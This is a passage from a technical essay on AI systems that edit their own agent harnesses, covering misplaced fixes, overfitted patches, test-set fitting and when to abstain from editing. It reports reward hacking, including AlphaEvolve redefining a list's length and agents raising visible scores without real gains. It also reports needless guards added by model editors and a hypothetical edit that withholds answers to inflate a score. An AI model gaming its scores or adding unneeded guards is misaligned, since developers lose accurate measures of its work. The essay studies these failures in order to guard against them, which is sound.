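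For the accounts team, the location would be the retrieval tool, and the cause would be that the tool drops the heading that gives the units. If the editor already treats the tool as the likely fault, the location adds no information, but the cause shows that the new version must keep that heading.

### What the editor is able to do

A correct diagnosis helps less when the editor can't carry out the repair. In LEAF, Sonnet succeeded in 61% of attempts even when it had the correct cause, partly because it dropped or missed objects. It kept hold of the object on its first grasp 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus. In *RGFL* (2026), a study of code repair, 70 bugs remained unfixed even after the researchers supplied the correct part of the code to edit. Finding the exact lines to change and writing the patch were both still major obstacles, so more precise localization might have helped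 with some of those bugs.

*DAAF* comes closest to testing lasting edits. Its customer-service agent has five stored items that can change, including a prompt and a support procedure. Each has a replacement written in advance, so the editor only has to choose the right item to replace. The table compares three approaches on 83 tasks that the agent had failed and 31 that it had completed.

| Approach | Correct item chosen | Failed tasks recovered | Completed tasks broken |
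|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with no edit | – | 12.0% | – |
| Language model reads the trace and chooses | 41.0% | 35.7% | 19.4% |
| DAAF, trained on the results of earlier edits | 80.7% | 62.7% | 3.2% |

Methods that chose the correct item more often also had more recoveries and fewer regressions. This link is partly true by definition, because an item counts as correct only if tests have shown that replacing it repairs the task. The methods also differ in more than their diagnoses. In a more direct test, the researchers kept DAAF's repair procedure but removed what it had learned about the effects of each edit. Recovery fell to 4.4%, below the 12.0% for changing nothing, so badly chosen edits can be worse than none.

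A diagnosis most helps an editor that could make the repair but wouldn't find the cause by itself. If the accounts team's editor can change the tool's code, learning about the dropped heading could save it from repeatedly rewriting the calculator's prompt, the way the robot agent kept moving cubes around on top of a lid. A stronger editor that would have inspected the tool anyway would only save some time. An editor that can change only prompts gains little, because it still can't restore the heading.

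## How a fix in the wrong place can raise the score

Even an editor that can't restore the missing heading can raise the accounts team's score. It could change the reviewer's prompt to have it multiply every amount taken from a table by 1,000. Many wrong answers would become right, but the retrieval tool would still drop headings.

The developers want a team that answers future questions correctly, and they use the measured score as a proxy, or stand-in, for that. A proxy improvement is a rise in the score that does not come from fixing the cause of the failures and may not hold on new tasks.

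### The reviewer's rule in numbers

Suppose the developers test the team on a development set of 100 questions. The answers to 20 of them come from tables in thousands of dollars, and the team gets all 20 wrong. The answers to another five come from tables in dollars, and the team gets all five right. The remaining 75 questions don't depend on a table's units, and the team gets 65 of those right, for a total score of 70.

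With the new rule, the 20 wrong answers become right and the 5 right ones become wrong. The score rises to 85, so an acceptance gate that compares totals would keep the edit.

The developers also have 100 held-out tasks, which nobody used to write the edit or decide whether to keep it. These contain 10 questions on tables in thousands, 30 on tables in dollars and 60 others. The team gets 50 of those 60 right. Each sum in the table below adds the correct answers for these three groups, in that order.

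| Version | Development set | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 0 + 5 + 65 = 70 | 0 + 30 + 50 = 80 |
| Reviewer multiplies by 1,000 | 20 + 0 + 65 = 85 | 10 + 0 + 50 = 60 |
| Tool restores the unit label | 20 + 5 + 65 = 90 | 10 + 30 + 50 = 90 |

If a set has t questions on tables in thousands and d on tables in dollars, the reviewer's rule changes the score by t − d. The rule therefore raises the score when t is greater than d and lowers it when t is less than d. Repairing the tool to restore the label changes the score by t, so it never lowers the score.

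The rule would also cause the gate to reject the correct repair. If the developers keep the rule and later fix the tool, the team converts figures in thousands twice, as in the earlier example of non-monotonic error. It then gets all 25 table questions wrong, and the development score falls from 85 to 65.

### Patches that pass the tests

Automated bug fixing has long had this problem. A repair program changes code until the tests pass, but tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A patch that passes all the tests is called plausible, and a plausible patch that is wrong on other inputs is called overfitted. Suppose a function should convert euros to cents, and its only test converts 5 euros. A patch that makes the function always return 500 will pass. An overfitted patch can also be outside the function that contains the bug, just as the reviewer's rule is outside the retrieval tool.

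Coding agents do something similar when they try to make programs faster or better. *SpecBench* (2026) reports experiments in which agents could see one set of evaluations but not another. On KernelBench, where agents speed up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the visible results without improving the hidden ones. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the share was 46.8%. These agents were trying to raise a score rather than fix a bug, so the figures don't show how often repairs are overfitted.

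Some repair programs also add checks that fixing the bug doesn't require. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether editors of agent harnesses do this when there is no bug. They showed five models the logs of a simple board game in which every move was marked legal. The models could turn on several optional guards, including one against violations of an unnamed "special rule", though no such violations occurred in these games.

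The models switched on that guard in 15 of 60 runs when a few of the games happened to repeat a square, and never when no game did. Some explained that the repeated moves probably broke a rule. One model produced 11 of the 15 cases, so the behavior may not be widespread, and it disappeared when the instructions stopped implying that something had failed. The guard changed no outcome and the score was already perfect, so a gate that checks only whether failures remain would not have rejected it.

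### Gains that don't depend on the diagnosis

An edit can also help for reasons unrelated to the failure that prompted it. For example, an instruction to reason step by step, or to put the answer on the last line, might improve results on many tasks regardless of what the editor thought had gone wrong.

Prompt optimizers are a good place to look for this effect. A model compares an agent's answer with the correct one and writes a criticism, which a model then uses to rewrite the prompt. Some developers call the criticism a "textual gradient", after the gradients used to adjust a neural network's parameters during training. If the analogy held, criticism based on wrong answer labels should make the prompt worse.

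In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested automatic prompt optimization with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they gave the optimizer wrong answers labelled as correct, for example by moving each multiple-choice answer to the next option. Final accuracy did not fall significantly in any comparison with correctly labelled runs.

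Their explanation is that the optimizer mostly learns the task's format and general advice, and rarely anything from a particular question. Another of their results supports this. Accuracy rose significantly on the science and arithmetic sets when they asked a model to improve the prompt without showing it any questions or failures.

The tests behind the finding about wrong labels could have missed a real effect. Melcer and colleagues ran each configuration 30 times when the optimizer adopted every new prompt, which gave each comparison a 79% chance of detecting a large drop of 0.8 standard deviations. When the optimizer first checked candidate prompts on a validation set, they ran each configuration only five times, and the chance was 12%. Smaller drops would be harder to detect in both cases. Feedback did have some effect, since removing all answer labels significantly lowered accuracy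 on the logic puzzles in the runs without validation.

One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles contained an emphatic but false instruction that these puzzles always have definite answers. In some of them, the solver can't determine whether a character is lying, so the correct answer is "unknown". The optimizer added the instruction after a critic model, in one run, wrongly insisted that three characters were all telling the truth, when the honesty of one couldn't be determined. Accuracy rose because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often, and that answer is seldom correct in this set. Like the reviewer's rule, the instruction depends on the mix of questions, and it would presumably lower accuracy on puzzles that often can't be solved.

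Other evidence suggests the choice of feedback can matter greatly. In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a prompt with 74.1% accuracy. One update based on a question the model had failed raised accuracy to 88.9%, while one based on a question it had answered correctly lowered accuracy to 38.5%. This is a single illustrative case, but feedback from failures also gave better results on each of three benchmarks. These results don't directly contradict Melcer and colleagues, who changed the answer labels, not the questions used for feedback.

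### Selection among lucky variants

Edits that do nothing can look like improvements if a system tries several and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the accounts team is right 70% of the time and an editor writes four useless variants. On a test of 16 questions, chance moves each score by a typical amount of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 16) = 0.115, or 11.5 points.

If chance affects each variant's score independently, the best of the four will on average score about 12 points above its true accuracy. On a test of 256 questions, the excess would be about 3 points.

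*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in small models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out questions. When the system used 16 questions to choose versions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

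The first rewrite of a crude, one-sentence instruction often helped. Later rewrites were better than the version they were meant to replace only 4% to 39% of the time, depending on the setting. Loops that started from a competent instruction had even less to gain. In one set of such runs, with 16 selection questions, the reported improvements on two classification tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

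The effect can exaggerate real improvements as well as create false ones. With 16 validation questions, the prompt optimizer GEPA's reported gain on one task was 38.8 points, while the held-out gain was 19.2. On another task, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. Developers can correct much of this by scoring the original and final versions on questions that weren't used to choose between versions. In Hu and Tang's loops, using 64 such questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

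*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in edits to whole harnesses. In 115 of 162 runs, the final test score was below the best validation score during the search. Differences between the validation and test tasks, rather than luck, could explain some of the drop.

### Fitting to the test tasks

Apart from luck, reusing the same tasks is a problem because an editor that reads failures from them can write instructions that suit those tasks and few others.

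In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an automatic editor rewrite an agent harness over several rounds. They divided the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for feedback, 10 for choosing a version of the harness and 34 held out for testing. Average success on the held-out tasks across three models was 63.2% both before and after the edits.

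They also asked how much of the gain on the editing tasks came from making more attempts. The unedited harness solved 67.6% of tasks in one attempt. Counting a task as solved if any of five successive edited versions solved it raised the rate to 79.0%, but five attempts with the unedited harness solved 82.0%. A developer who saw only the first two numbers might have credited the edits with an 11-point improvement.

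An edit can also fit a whole benchmark rather than its individual tasks. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four existing harness editors on a set of legal tasks, then tested the edited harnesses on unseen legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of office work.

| Harness | Legal tasks used for editing | Unseen legal tasks | Other office benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
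| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All four editors improved the agent's results on unseen legal tasks, so they hadn't merely memorised answers, but two of them made it slightly worse at other office work. Testing only on held-out legal tasks would have missed this decline. RRSI, the researchers' own method, limits how many changes an edit can combine and rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers. Of the four, RRSI produced the smallest gain on the tasks used for editing and the largest on the other benchmarks.

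Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, give the difference between the two kinds of gain a name, the harness adaptation gap:

gap = gain on development tasks − gain on held-out tasks

In one experiment, models built harnesses for playing unfamiliar puzzle games and revised them twice, using feedback from five games. Over 27 independent attempts, the score rose by 8.42 points on those five games and by 2.80 on 20 held-out games. The gap was 5.62 points, with a 95% interval from 1.78 to 9.77. The held-out gain could be due to chance, because its interval ran from −1.44 to 7.35.

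An edit in the right place can also have a gap between its development and held-out gains. In the accounts example, the reviewer's rule has a gap of 15 − (−20) = 35 points. Repairing the tool to restore the label has a gap of 20 − 10 = 10 points, because the development set has twice as many questions on tables in thousands as the held-out set. The held-out gain is a better guide than the gap, since it is negative for the rule and positive for the repaired tool.

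Repeated editing can lower the score even on familiar kinds of task. In the *STEVE* example, further updates based on failures produced a prompt of more than 1,000 tokens. After 12 updates, accuracy had dropped from 88.9% to 73.2%, slightly below its starting level. Xu and colleagues therefore test each new prompt on 20 of the questions that the original prompt answered correctly, and initially give a loss on these questions 1.5 times the weight of a gain on failed ones.

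That test would probably still accept the reviewer's rule. The rule fixes 20 of the team's 30 failures on the development set (67%) and breaks five of the 70 correct answers (7%). Even with the loss weighted 1.5 times, it is much smaller than the gain. A regression test detects only harm that shows up on its questions, and this development set has few tables in dollars.

Some self-editing systems do improve on tasks outside the set they learn from. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports higher success rates for all nine combinations of model and benchmark it tried, with no loss on a second set of tasks. But its acceptance rule required no loss on the second set, so those tasks partly determined which edits were kept. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found a large benefit in long games. When Claude Opus 4.8 could revise its harness while playing each game in ARC-AGI-3, its average score was 77.5, compared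 with 43.3 when it could revise only its play. Each harness had to work only for the game being played, so the aim was to fit it closely to that game.

### Edits that change the measurement

An edit can raise a score by changing which questions count toward it. Suppose the accounts team's test script ignores questions that the team declines to answer. An editor could tell the reviewer to withhold every answer based on a table. The score would then be 65/75, or 87%, which is higher than the score with the rule about multiplying by 1,000, but the team would no longer answer any question about a table.

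When a system finds a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure, researchers call it reward hacking. This is common in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the better ones. One user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of the list's length. A critic agent looked for loopholes before each experiment began, but new ones still appeared.

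*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a variant whose score is inflated by a trick like this may become the parent of many later variants, which inherit the trick. Its system, Vesper, has a separate agent read the code of each successful candidate and bars any candidate that exploits the evaluation from becoming a parent.

Selecting for high scores doesn't always make reward hacking worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents that rewrote their own harnesses and were selected by a numerical grade. On 38 test cases of a kind the grade didn't cover, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for a later agent and 32% for an even later one. The study doesn't identify which edits were responsible.

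### Did the failure guide the edit?

To test whether a failure shapes the edit it prompts, Rong He uses a measure called directedness, which is how much more often an edit repairs the failure that prompted it than the system's other failures. For an edit prompted by failure e,

d = Y(e) − average of Y over the other failures

where Y is 1 if the edited system now succeeds at a task and 0 if it still fails. Directedness is the average of d over many edits.

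The accounts team has 30 failures on its development set, and the missing label causes 20 of them. If the editor is shown one of these 20 and restores the label, it repairs that failure and 19 of the other 29, so d = 1 − 19/29 = 0.34. The reviewer's rule repairs the same failures, so its d is also 0.34. A positive d is therefore evidence that an edit responded to the failure, but not that it removed the cause.

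Rong He applied the measure to public logs from six runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In most rounds, that system picks one of a coding agent's failed tasks at random. A model reads the log of that task and the results of hidden tests, then must propose a general improvement. A coding agent carries out the proposal without seeing the failure.

Suppose the failure that prompted an edit, its target, had no influence on the edit. Because the choice of target is random, an edit that repairs 10% of the agent's failures would then have a 10% chance of repairing its target. Over 145 edits, these chances add up to 16.4 expected repairs. The edits repaired 12 of their targets, a rate of 8.3%, compared with 11.6% for the agents' other failures. The difference of −3.3 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 2.0, so there is no sign that edits were more likely to repair their targets than other failures.

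If edits had truly repaired their targets 8 percentage points more often, the test would have had an 89% chance of detecting the difference. For a 6-point difference the chance was 72%, so the test could have missed a small advantage.

The proposals suggest why directedness was low. Early in one run, three different failures from two software projects all led to the same suggestion, to let the agent replace a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That is sensible advice for almost any coding agent, whichever task it has just failed.

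A typical edit in the main run repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average change in score was 1.1 points, yet the best agent solved 50% of its tasks. Rong He simulated the run with edits that were sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful, with an average true effect of zero, and kept the system's rules for choosing which agents to edit. The best simulated agent had a median score of 51%, and in 90% of simulations it scored between 37% and 65%. In another real run, each new working agent replaced the last regardless of its score. The best score there was 23%, compared with 24% in the matching simulation.

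Selection among good and bad edits is enough to produce the observed rise, even if the edits have no effect on average. Selection may not be the true explanation, since the simulation's settings came from the same logs and other processes could produce a similar rise. Editing skill might also have helped in a way that directedness doesn't measure. On software-repair tasks, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing, so the selection step had more working agents to choose from.

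### Directed edits that lowered the score

In a controlled experiment, Rong He found the reverse, with some edits repairing their targets but making the system worse. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of instructions. The same model then received one failed question with the correct answer, wrote a diagnosis and revised the instructions.

Of 27 edits, 14 repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the edits lowered the score by an average of 19.0 points from a starting score of 79.4%, and only four raised it. On average, an edit repaired about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers.

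More than half of the broken answers failed because the model ran out of space before answering, used the wrong format or left out the final answer line. One line of the original instructions had prevented these failures by limiting the length of the reasoning and specifying the answer format. Edits lowered the score by an average of 4.9 points when they kept this line and 26.0 points when they rewrote it. Longer outputs and more lenient grading recovered about half of the overall loss, but the average edit still lowered the score by 9.8 points.

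In another test, some of the instructions were deliberately faulty. One rule was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and another was to write counts in words. The model initially scored 53.3% with these instructions, and edits raised its score by an average of 5.4 points.

The editor handled the two rules differently. In five of six rounding failures, it recognized that the agent shouldn't have rounded, and it restricted the rule. In the counting failures, the agent had followed the faulty rule and written "five" where the answer key had "5", but in six of 12 cases the editor attributed the failure to the agent not following the rule. None of the 12 edits stopped the rule from causing failures, and two stated it more firmly. The editor's instructions were to preserve the answer format, which might explain why it didn't fix the rule. Yet when Rong He relaxed those instructions,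 only one of 11 edits fixed the problem.

The accounts team's editor could make the same mistake by telling the calculator to copy figures more carefully. The calculator copied 48,200 exactly as it received it, so the new instruction would not change any of the wrong answers.

### Held-out results and known fault locations

A second study used 240 held-out questions, added another small model, Phi-4-mini, and did not let the editor change the instructions about answer format. For the same failed question, the editor saw either that failure or a different one from the same category. Seeing the actual failure made Qwen's edits 20.0 percentage points more likely to repair it, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 31.8. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points, which could be due to chance.

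Repairing the target didn't reliably improve held-out accuracy. When the instructions contained no planted fault, Qwen's edits lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points, depending on the feedback and how much the editor could change. When the instructions contained the faulty rounding rule, the edits raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.4 points.

Longer runs showed the same contrast. After eight rounds with a planted rule, editing the whole set of instructions gained 14.5 points, editing one section at a time gained 13.3, and GEPA gained 14.4. Without a planted rule, all three ended within a point of where they started. The presence of a fault to remove seems to have mattered more than the editing procedure, although the sound and faulty instructions also differed in other ways, such as how much room they left for improvement.

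Knowing where to edit could make up for being shown an irrelevant failure. After seeing a failure from another category, Qwen repaired 65% of the held-out errors caused by the rounding rule when it could change only the arithmetic section, compared with 8% when it could rewrite everything.

Both the location and a relevant failure mattered for an agent that answered questions about a simulated shop by writing short programs that called a library of helper functions. Rong He planted bugs in the library. One function read only the first page of a customer's orders, and another used the subtotal instead of the amount paid.

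Editors that saw a relevant failure but had no information about the bug's location gained 4.4 points on held-out questions. Those also restricted to the right function gained 11.2 points. Some of this difference arose because more than half of the unrestricted rewrites left the agent unchanged. Among editors restricted to the right function, those that saw a relevant failure repaired 90% of the held-out errors caused by the bug, while those that saw an unrelated failure repaired 26%.

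These gains came from giving the editor a correct location, which it would normally have to find itself. In a separate test on the reasoning questions, the editor chose which section of the instructions to change. Editing the section Qwen chose raised held-out accuracy by 2.7 points more than editing a random section outside the failed question's category. Phi-4-mini's choices made no clear difference compared with random ones.

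### When one cause explains many failures

The shop agent's edits were no more likely to repair a failure when the editor saw that failure than when it saw another of the same type. The failures may still have been informative, since questions of the same type often failed because of the same bug, and the editor could find it from any one of them.

A diagnosis can therefore be useful even when directedness is low. Suppose the missing label caused all of the accounts team's failures. Restoring it would repair the failure the editor saw and every other failure, so d = 1 − 1 = 0, even though the diagnosis and the edit were both correct.

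A simple model makes the relationship clearer. Suppose each failure has one cause, the editor can reach all the causes, and fixing a cause always repairs its failures. Let πᵢ be the share of failures due to cause i, and let a be the probability that the editor correctly identifies the cause of the failure it sees. If wrong guesses don't favour any particular failure, the expected directedness is

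D = a × Σᵢ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)

For an editor that is always right, D is 0 with one cause, 0.5 with two equally common causes and 0.9 with ten. Rong He's full version also allows for failures that no edit can fix, for example because the underlying model lacks the ability to do the task. If every failure is of this kind, D is 0 however good the diagnosis is.

This leaves several possible explanations for the Darwin Gödel Machine: the diagnoses may have been poor, they may have been right but led to inadequate edits, or the causes may have been out of reach of the edits. A cause shared by most failures is a less plausible general explanation, because removing it should have repaired far more than the 11.6% of the agent's other failures that the average edit repaired.

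To tell such cases apart, Rong He recommends recording three results for every edit: whether it repaired the failure that prompted it, how many other failures it repaired, and how many correct answers it broke. On the accounts team's development set, the reviewer's rule and the repaired tool differ only in the third result, because the rule breaks the five correct answers from tables in dollars and the repaired tool does not.

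## When a system should leave itself unchanged

Suppose the accounts team's editor can't determine whether the fault lies in the reviewer's prompt or the retrieval tool, and the development set has no tables in dollars to expose a bad rule. The editor could guess, or it could abstain, which means making no edit and instead waiting, gathering evidence or referring the case to someone else.

### Forms of abstention

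A system can wait for a failure to recur before changing itself. In *EMAS* (2026), a team of agents revises itself only after several runs support the same diagnosis. HarnessFix and the sports service built by Chen and colleagues also combine evidence from related failures before editing. *EMAS* tested its safeguards over 20 versions of a team that solves Game24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Waiting for recurrence limited the damage from noisy evidence, but the team still needed an acceptance gate. Removing the gate lowered the best accuracy from 94.73% to 65.56% and raised the average loss at each revision from 0.28 to 7.93 percentage points.

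Recurrence also can't correct a systematic mistake. If a diagnosing model attributes an error to the calculator whenever a bare number appears, it will do so again after every revenue error.

The editor can also run another test, such as replaying the failed run both with the heading restored and with nothing changed. If a user is waiting for an answer, the system can correct only the current run. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) do this by identifying a continuous stretch of suspected steps instead of a single one. A model scores each step, and the researchers use labelled failures to set a cut-off. For a new failure, the stretch contains the decisive error at least 80% of the time on average. The system then restarts from the beginning of the stretch with a record of the failed attempt.

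The stretch has to be long to meet this guarantee. On Who&When, with an older model doing the scoring, the best version ruled out only about 31% of the trace. In tests on maths problems with planted faults, restarting from the start of the stretch succeeded 68% to 77% of the time, compared with 67% to 76% for restarting from the single most suspicious step. The differences were within the margin of error. When faults came early, the method repeated 90% of the steps.

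A mistaken correction to one run may do little harm. Canale and Soulis had five models watch 25 runs that were going to succeed, and each model intervened needlessly in one to eight of them. On average, the success rate on these runs changed by less than one percentage point. A mistaken lasting edit to the system would also affect every later run.

The remaining option is to refer the case to a person. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes CoreSec, which diagnoses faults in large computer networks. When its evidence is inconclusive, CoreSec suppresses automatic repairs and sends the on-call engineers a structured summary. About 39% of its abstentions involve conflicting signals. Engineers told the developers that they spend 20 minutes disproving a confident wrong diagnosis before they can start the real work. *Diviner* (2026), which describes a similar system, also notes that an unresolved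 case leaves the engineer investigating, but plausible, unsupported advice can send the engineer in the wrong direction.

A system can stay unchanged because it abstained from a repair or because it never noticed the failure, and counting edits doesn't show which happened. Only abstaining leaves a record of the failure that the system or a person can return to. If the system missed the failure, nobody knows that anything needs attention.

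### A rule for when to edit

The choice between editing and abstaining depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right, G the gain from a right edit, H the loss from a wrong one, and c the cost of writing and testing the edit. All but p must be in the same units, such as correct answers per 100 questions. If leaving the system alone counts as zero, the expected value of editing is

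pG − (1 − p)H − c

This is positive when

p > (H + c) / (G + H)

Suppose a right edit gains 10 answers, a wrong edit loses 20, and making the edit uses negligible resources. The system should edit only if p is above 20/30, or 2/3. A loss of twice the gain is plausible, since some edits described earlier broke about four correct answers for every failure they repaired.

An acceptance gate lowers the threshold. If it prevents 80% of the harm and blocks no good edits, H falls from 20 to 4 and the threshold becomes 4/14, or about 29%. A diagnosis with a 50% chance of being right is then worth acting on, though it wouldn't be without the gate.

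The same arithmetic shows when another test is worthwhile. Suppose p is 0.5 and there is no gate, so editing immediately would lose 5 answers on average. A replay test confirms 90% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. If the system edits only after a confirmation, the expected value is

0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2.5

The test is worth running if it costs less than the equivalent of 2.5 answers.

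### When the rule goes wrong

The rule needs a reliable p for the particular failure, and agents tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded only 22% of the time. If diagnoses were equally overconfident, a system with G = 10 and H = 20 would predict an average gain of 3.1 answers per edit but lose an average of 13.4.

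*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was too high, though still useful for ranking cases. A team could recalibrate it against its record of past diagnoses, but that record goes out of date as the team edits itself, because the easy faults disappear and new ones appear. The guarantee from Feng and colleagues has the same weakness, since it requires new failures to resemble the labelled ones. It also holds only on average over many failures, so it doesn't give the probability for a single case.

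The 80% figure for the gate applies only if its tests include the tasks a bad edit would break. *HarnessX* (2026) rejects any edit that makes the agent fail, in two attempts, even one task it had previously solved. In one experiment, five edits of the same type passed this test while their small harmful effects built up. The sixth then caused a 14% regression, although no single edit had broken the rule. Edits that produce no working agent are much easier to catch, and the only loss is c. About half the edits were of this kind in a Darwin Gödel Machine run that Rong He analysed.

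A gate can also check whether the edit caused the improvement. Like *Trace-to-Architecture*, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) records predictions for each edit, then compares them with the next round of results. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) requires evidence that links an improvement to the edit. In 19 comparisons, its gate accepted five edits, whereas a rule based only on the score would have accepted ten. Six of the edits that the gate didn't accept had raised the score. Some of these six may have raised it by luck and others may have been useful, but replaying the gate's decisions can't show which.

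The rule also treats every edit after a right diagnosis as good and every edit after a wrong one as bad. In the cloud-service experiments by Clark and colleagues, many repairs failed after a correct diagnosis and many succeeded after a wrong one. Suppose edits succeed 75% of the time after a right diagnosis and 25% of the time after a wrong one, and each failed edit costs 20 answers. The average values are then

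- after a right diagnosis: 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5
- after a wrong diagnosis: 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 20 = −12.5

The threshold rises from 2/3 (67%) to 12.5/15 (83%). Repairs that happen to work after a wrong diagnosis lower the threshold, but in this example bad edits after correct diagnoses raise it by more.

### Filtering repairs at Google

The most detailed test of abstention before a repair comes from ordinary software. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) added two filters to an agent that fixes bugs in Google's code. The filters were meant to keep the developers who review the agent's patches from wasting time on bad ones.

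Bug abstention filters out bugs before the repair agent attempts them. A language model reads the bug's title and description, but not the code, and predicts "success" or "failure" for the repair agent. The agent attempts the repair only if the model assigns "success" a probability of at least 0.5. The prompt includes five guidelines that the researchers wrote after studying 50 other bugs. For example, a promising report describes the problem clearly, points to a precise place in the code and suggests a small, local fix.

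The filter after the repair is called patch validation. It works in four stages:

1. Reject patches that fail the build or the relevant tests.
2. Reject attempts in which the agent's own last test failed.
3. Have a model write a specification for a correct fix, based on the bug report and the original versions of the files that the agent changed.
4. Have a model compare the patch with the specification and give a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score.

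The system can accept every patch with a positive verdict, or only those with the highest scores.

The main evaluation used 174 bugs reported by people. Each bug had a test, hidden from the agent, that failed before the real fix and passed after it. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug. The table shows how often a patch that passed the filters was correct. The last two columns are approximate counts that assume a developer saw one patch for each remaining bug.

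| Filters | Bugs left | Correct patches | Number correct | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Abstention only | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Abstention and positive verdict | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Abstention and top 25% of scores | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Abstention and top 10% of scores | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

The strictest setting removes almost all the wrong patches, but also most of the correct ones. Abstention alone discards many bugs the agent could have fixed. The published rates imply that the agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and that only about 17 of these passed the abstention filter.

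Cambronero and colleagues also tested validation alone on bugs reported by machines. These reports contain precise evidence, so the researchers assumed all the bugs were suitable for repair. On 198 crashes caused by missing values, the strictest setting raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. On 50 bugs found by tools that detect problems such as memory errors, it raised the share from 50% to 62%. In this second group, a developer who looked at four patches that passed the bug's own test had a 74% chance of seeing a good one, so reviewing more patches worked better than filtering.

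In one mistake, the agent's patch changed the number format everywhere, although the bug report covered only a particular case. The generated specification named the right function but left out the condition, and the validator accepted the patch. The accounts team's rule to multiply every amount by 1,000 is also too broad, and a validator with an incomplete specification might accept it too.

These results can be used to estimate how a realistic gate would affect the decision rule. If a gate keeps a share a of the right edits and lets through a share b of the wrong ones, the condition becomes

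p > (bH + c) / (aG + bH)

The strictest validation kept about 16% of correct patches and 4% of wrong ones. With G = 10 and H = 20, the threshold is 1/3, ignoring the work of writing and testing edits. If that work counts as a loss of one answer per edit, the threshold rises to 75%, higher than the 70% with no gate, because a gate that rejects nearly everything leaves little gain to offset the loss. The setting that accepts the top 25% of scores kept about 36% of correct patches and 13% of wrong ones, which gives a threshold of 58% with the same loss per edit. These figures are rough because the researchers averaged one share over bugs and the other over patches.

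The study shows that for ordinary software, filtering both before and after the repair works better than filtering at only one of those stages. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a validator readily accepts a patch it is shown, whereas the abstention model assesses only the quality of the report.

Much remains untested for agents that edit themselves. At Google a person reviews each patch, so rejecting a bad one usually takes a few minutes. An unattended system would install it, and without a further gate, even the strictest setting's 53% is below the example's 2/3 threshold. The abstention model predicts whether the repair agent will succeed, not whether a diagnosis is right. Every human-reported bug in the test had a known fix in the code, so the filter was never tested on failures caused by a bad grader or by the underlying model's limits. The repair agent also stayed the same throughout,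 whereas a self-edit can change the agent that makes the next diagnosis.

### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

ContextEvo, described in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), can edit its own harness or leave it unchanged. It is designed to change only how information reaches the model, such as how the harness shortens tool results or summarises earlier work. The system keeps a diagnosis only if the evidence separates failed runs from successful ones and supports a particular type of fault and place to edit. If no diagnosis qualifies, it makes an empty update. The editor is also instructed to consider whether it would be best to make no edit.

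Several numerical screens put this into practice. For a simple measurement, such as the number of characters a tool returns, the medians for low-scoring and high-scoring runs must differ by more than 25%. Long runs are both harder and more likely to have crowded contexts, so another screen compares only runs with at least the median number of model calls. It splits them in half by final context size, and the failure rate must be at least 40 percentage points higher in the half with larger contexts.

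When these comparisons are inconclusive, ContextEvo replays one decision up to five times with the original context and up to five times with a changed one. It checks only the model's next action, so the test can show that the missing information affected a decision, but not that restoring it would make the task succeed. If the action varies even when the context stays the same, ContextEvo doesn't count that variation as support for an edit.

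A true diagnosis can fail this kind of screen. Suppose all the accounts team's questions need a table, and the tool drops the table's heading in every run. Some runs still succeed because the table was already in dollars, so "the heading was missing" doesn't separate failures from successes. A more precise diagnosis, "the tool dropped a heading that changed the units", would separate them.

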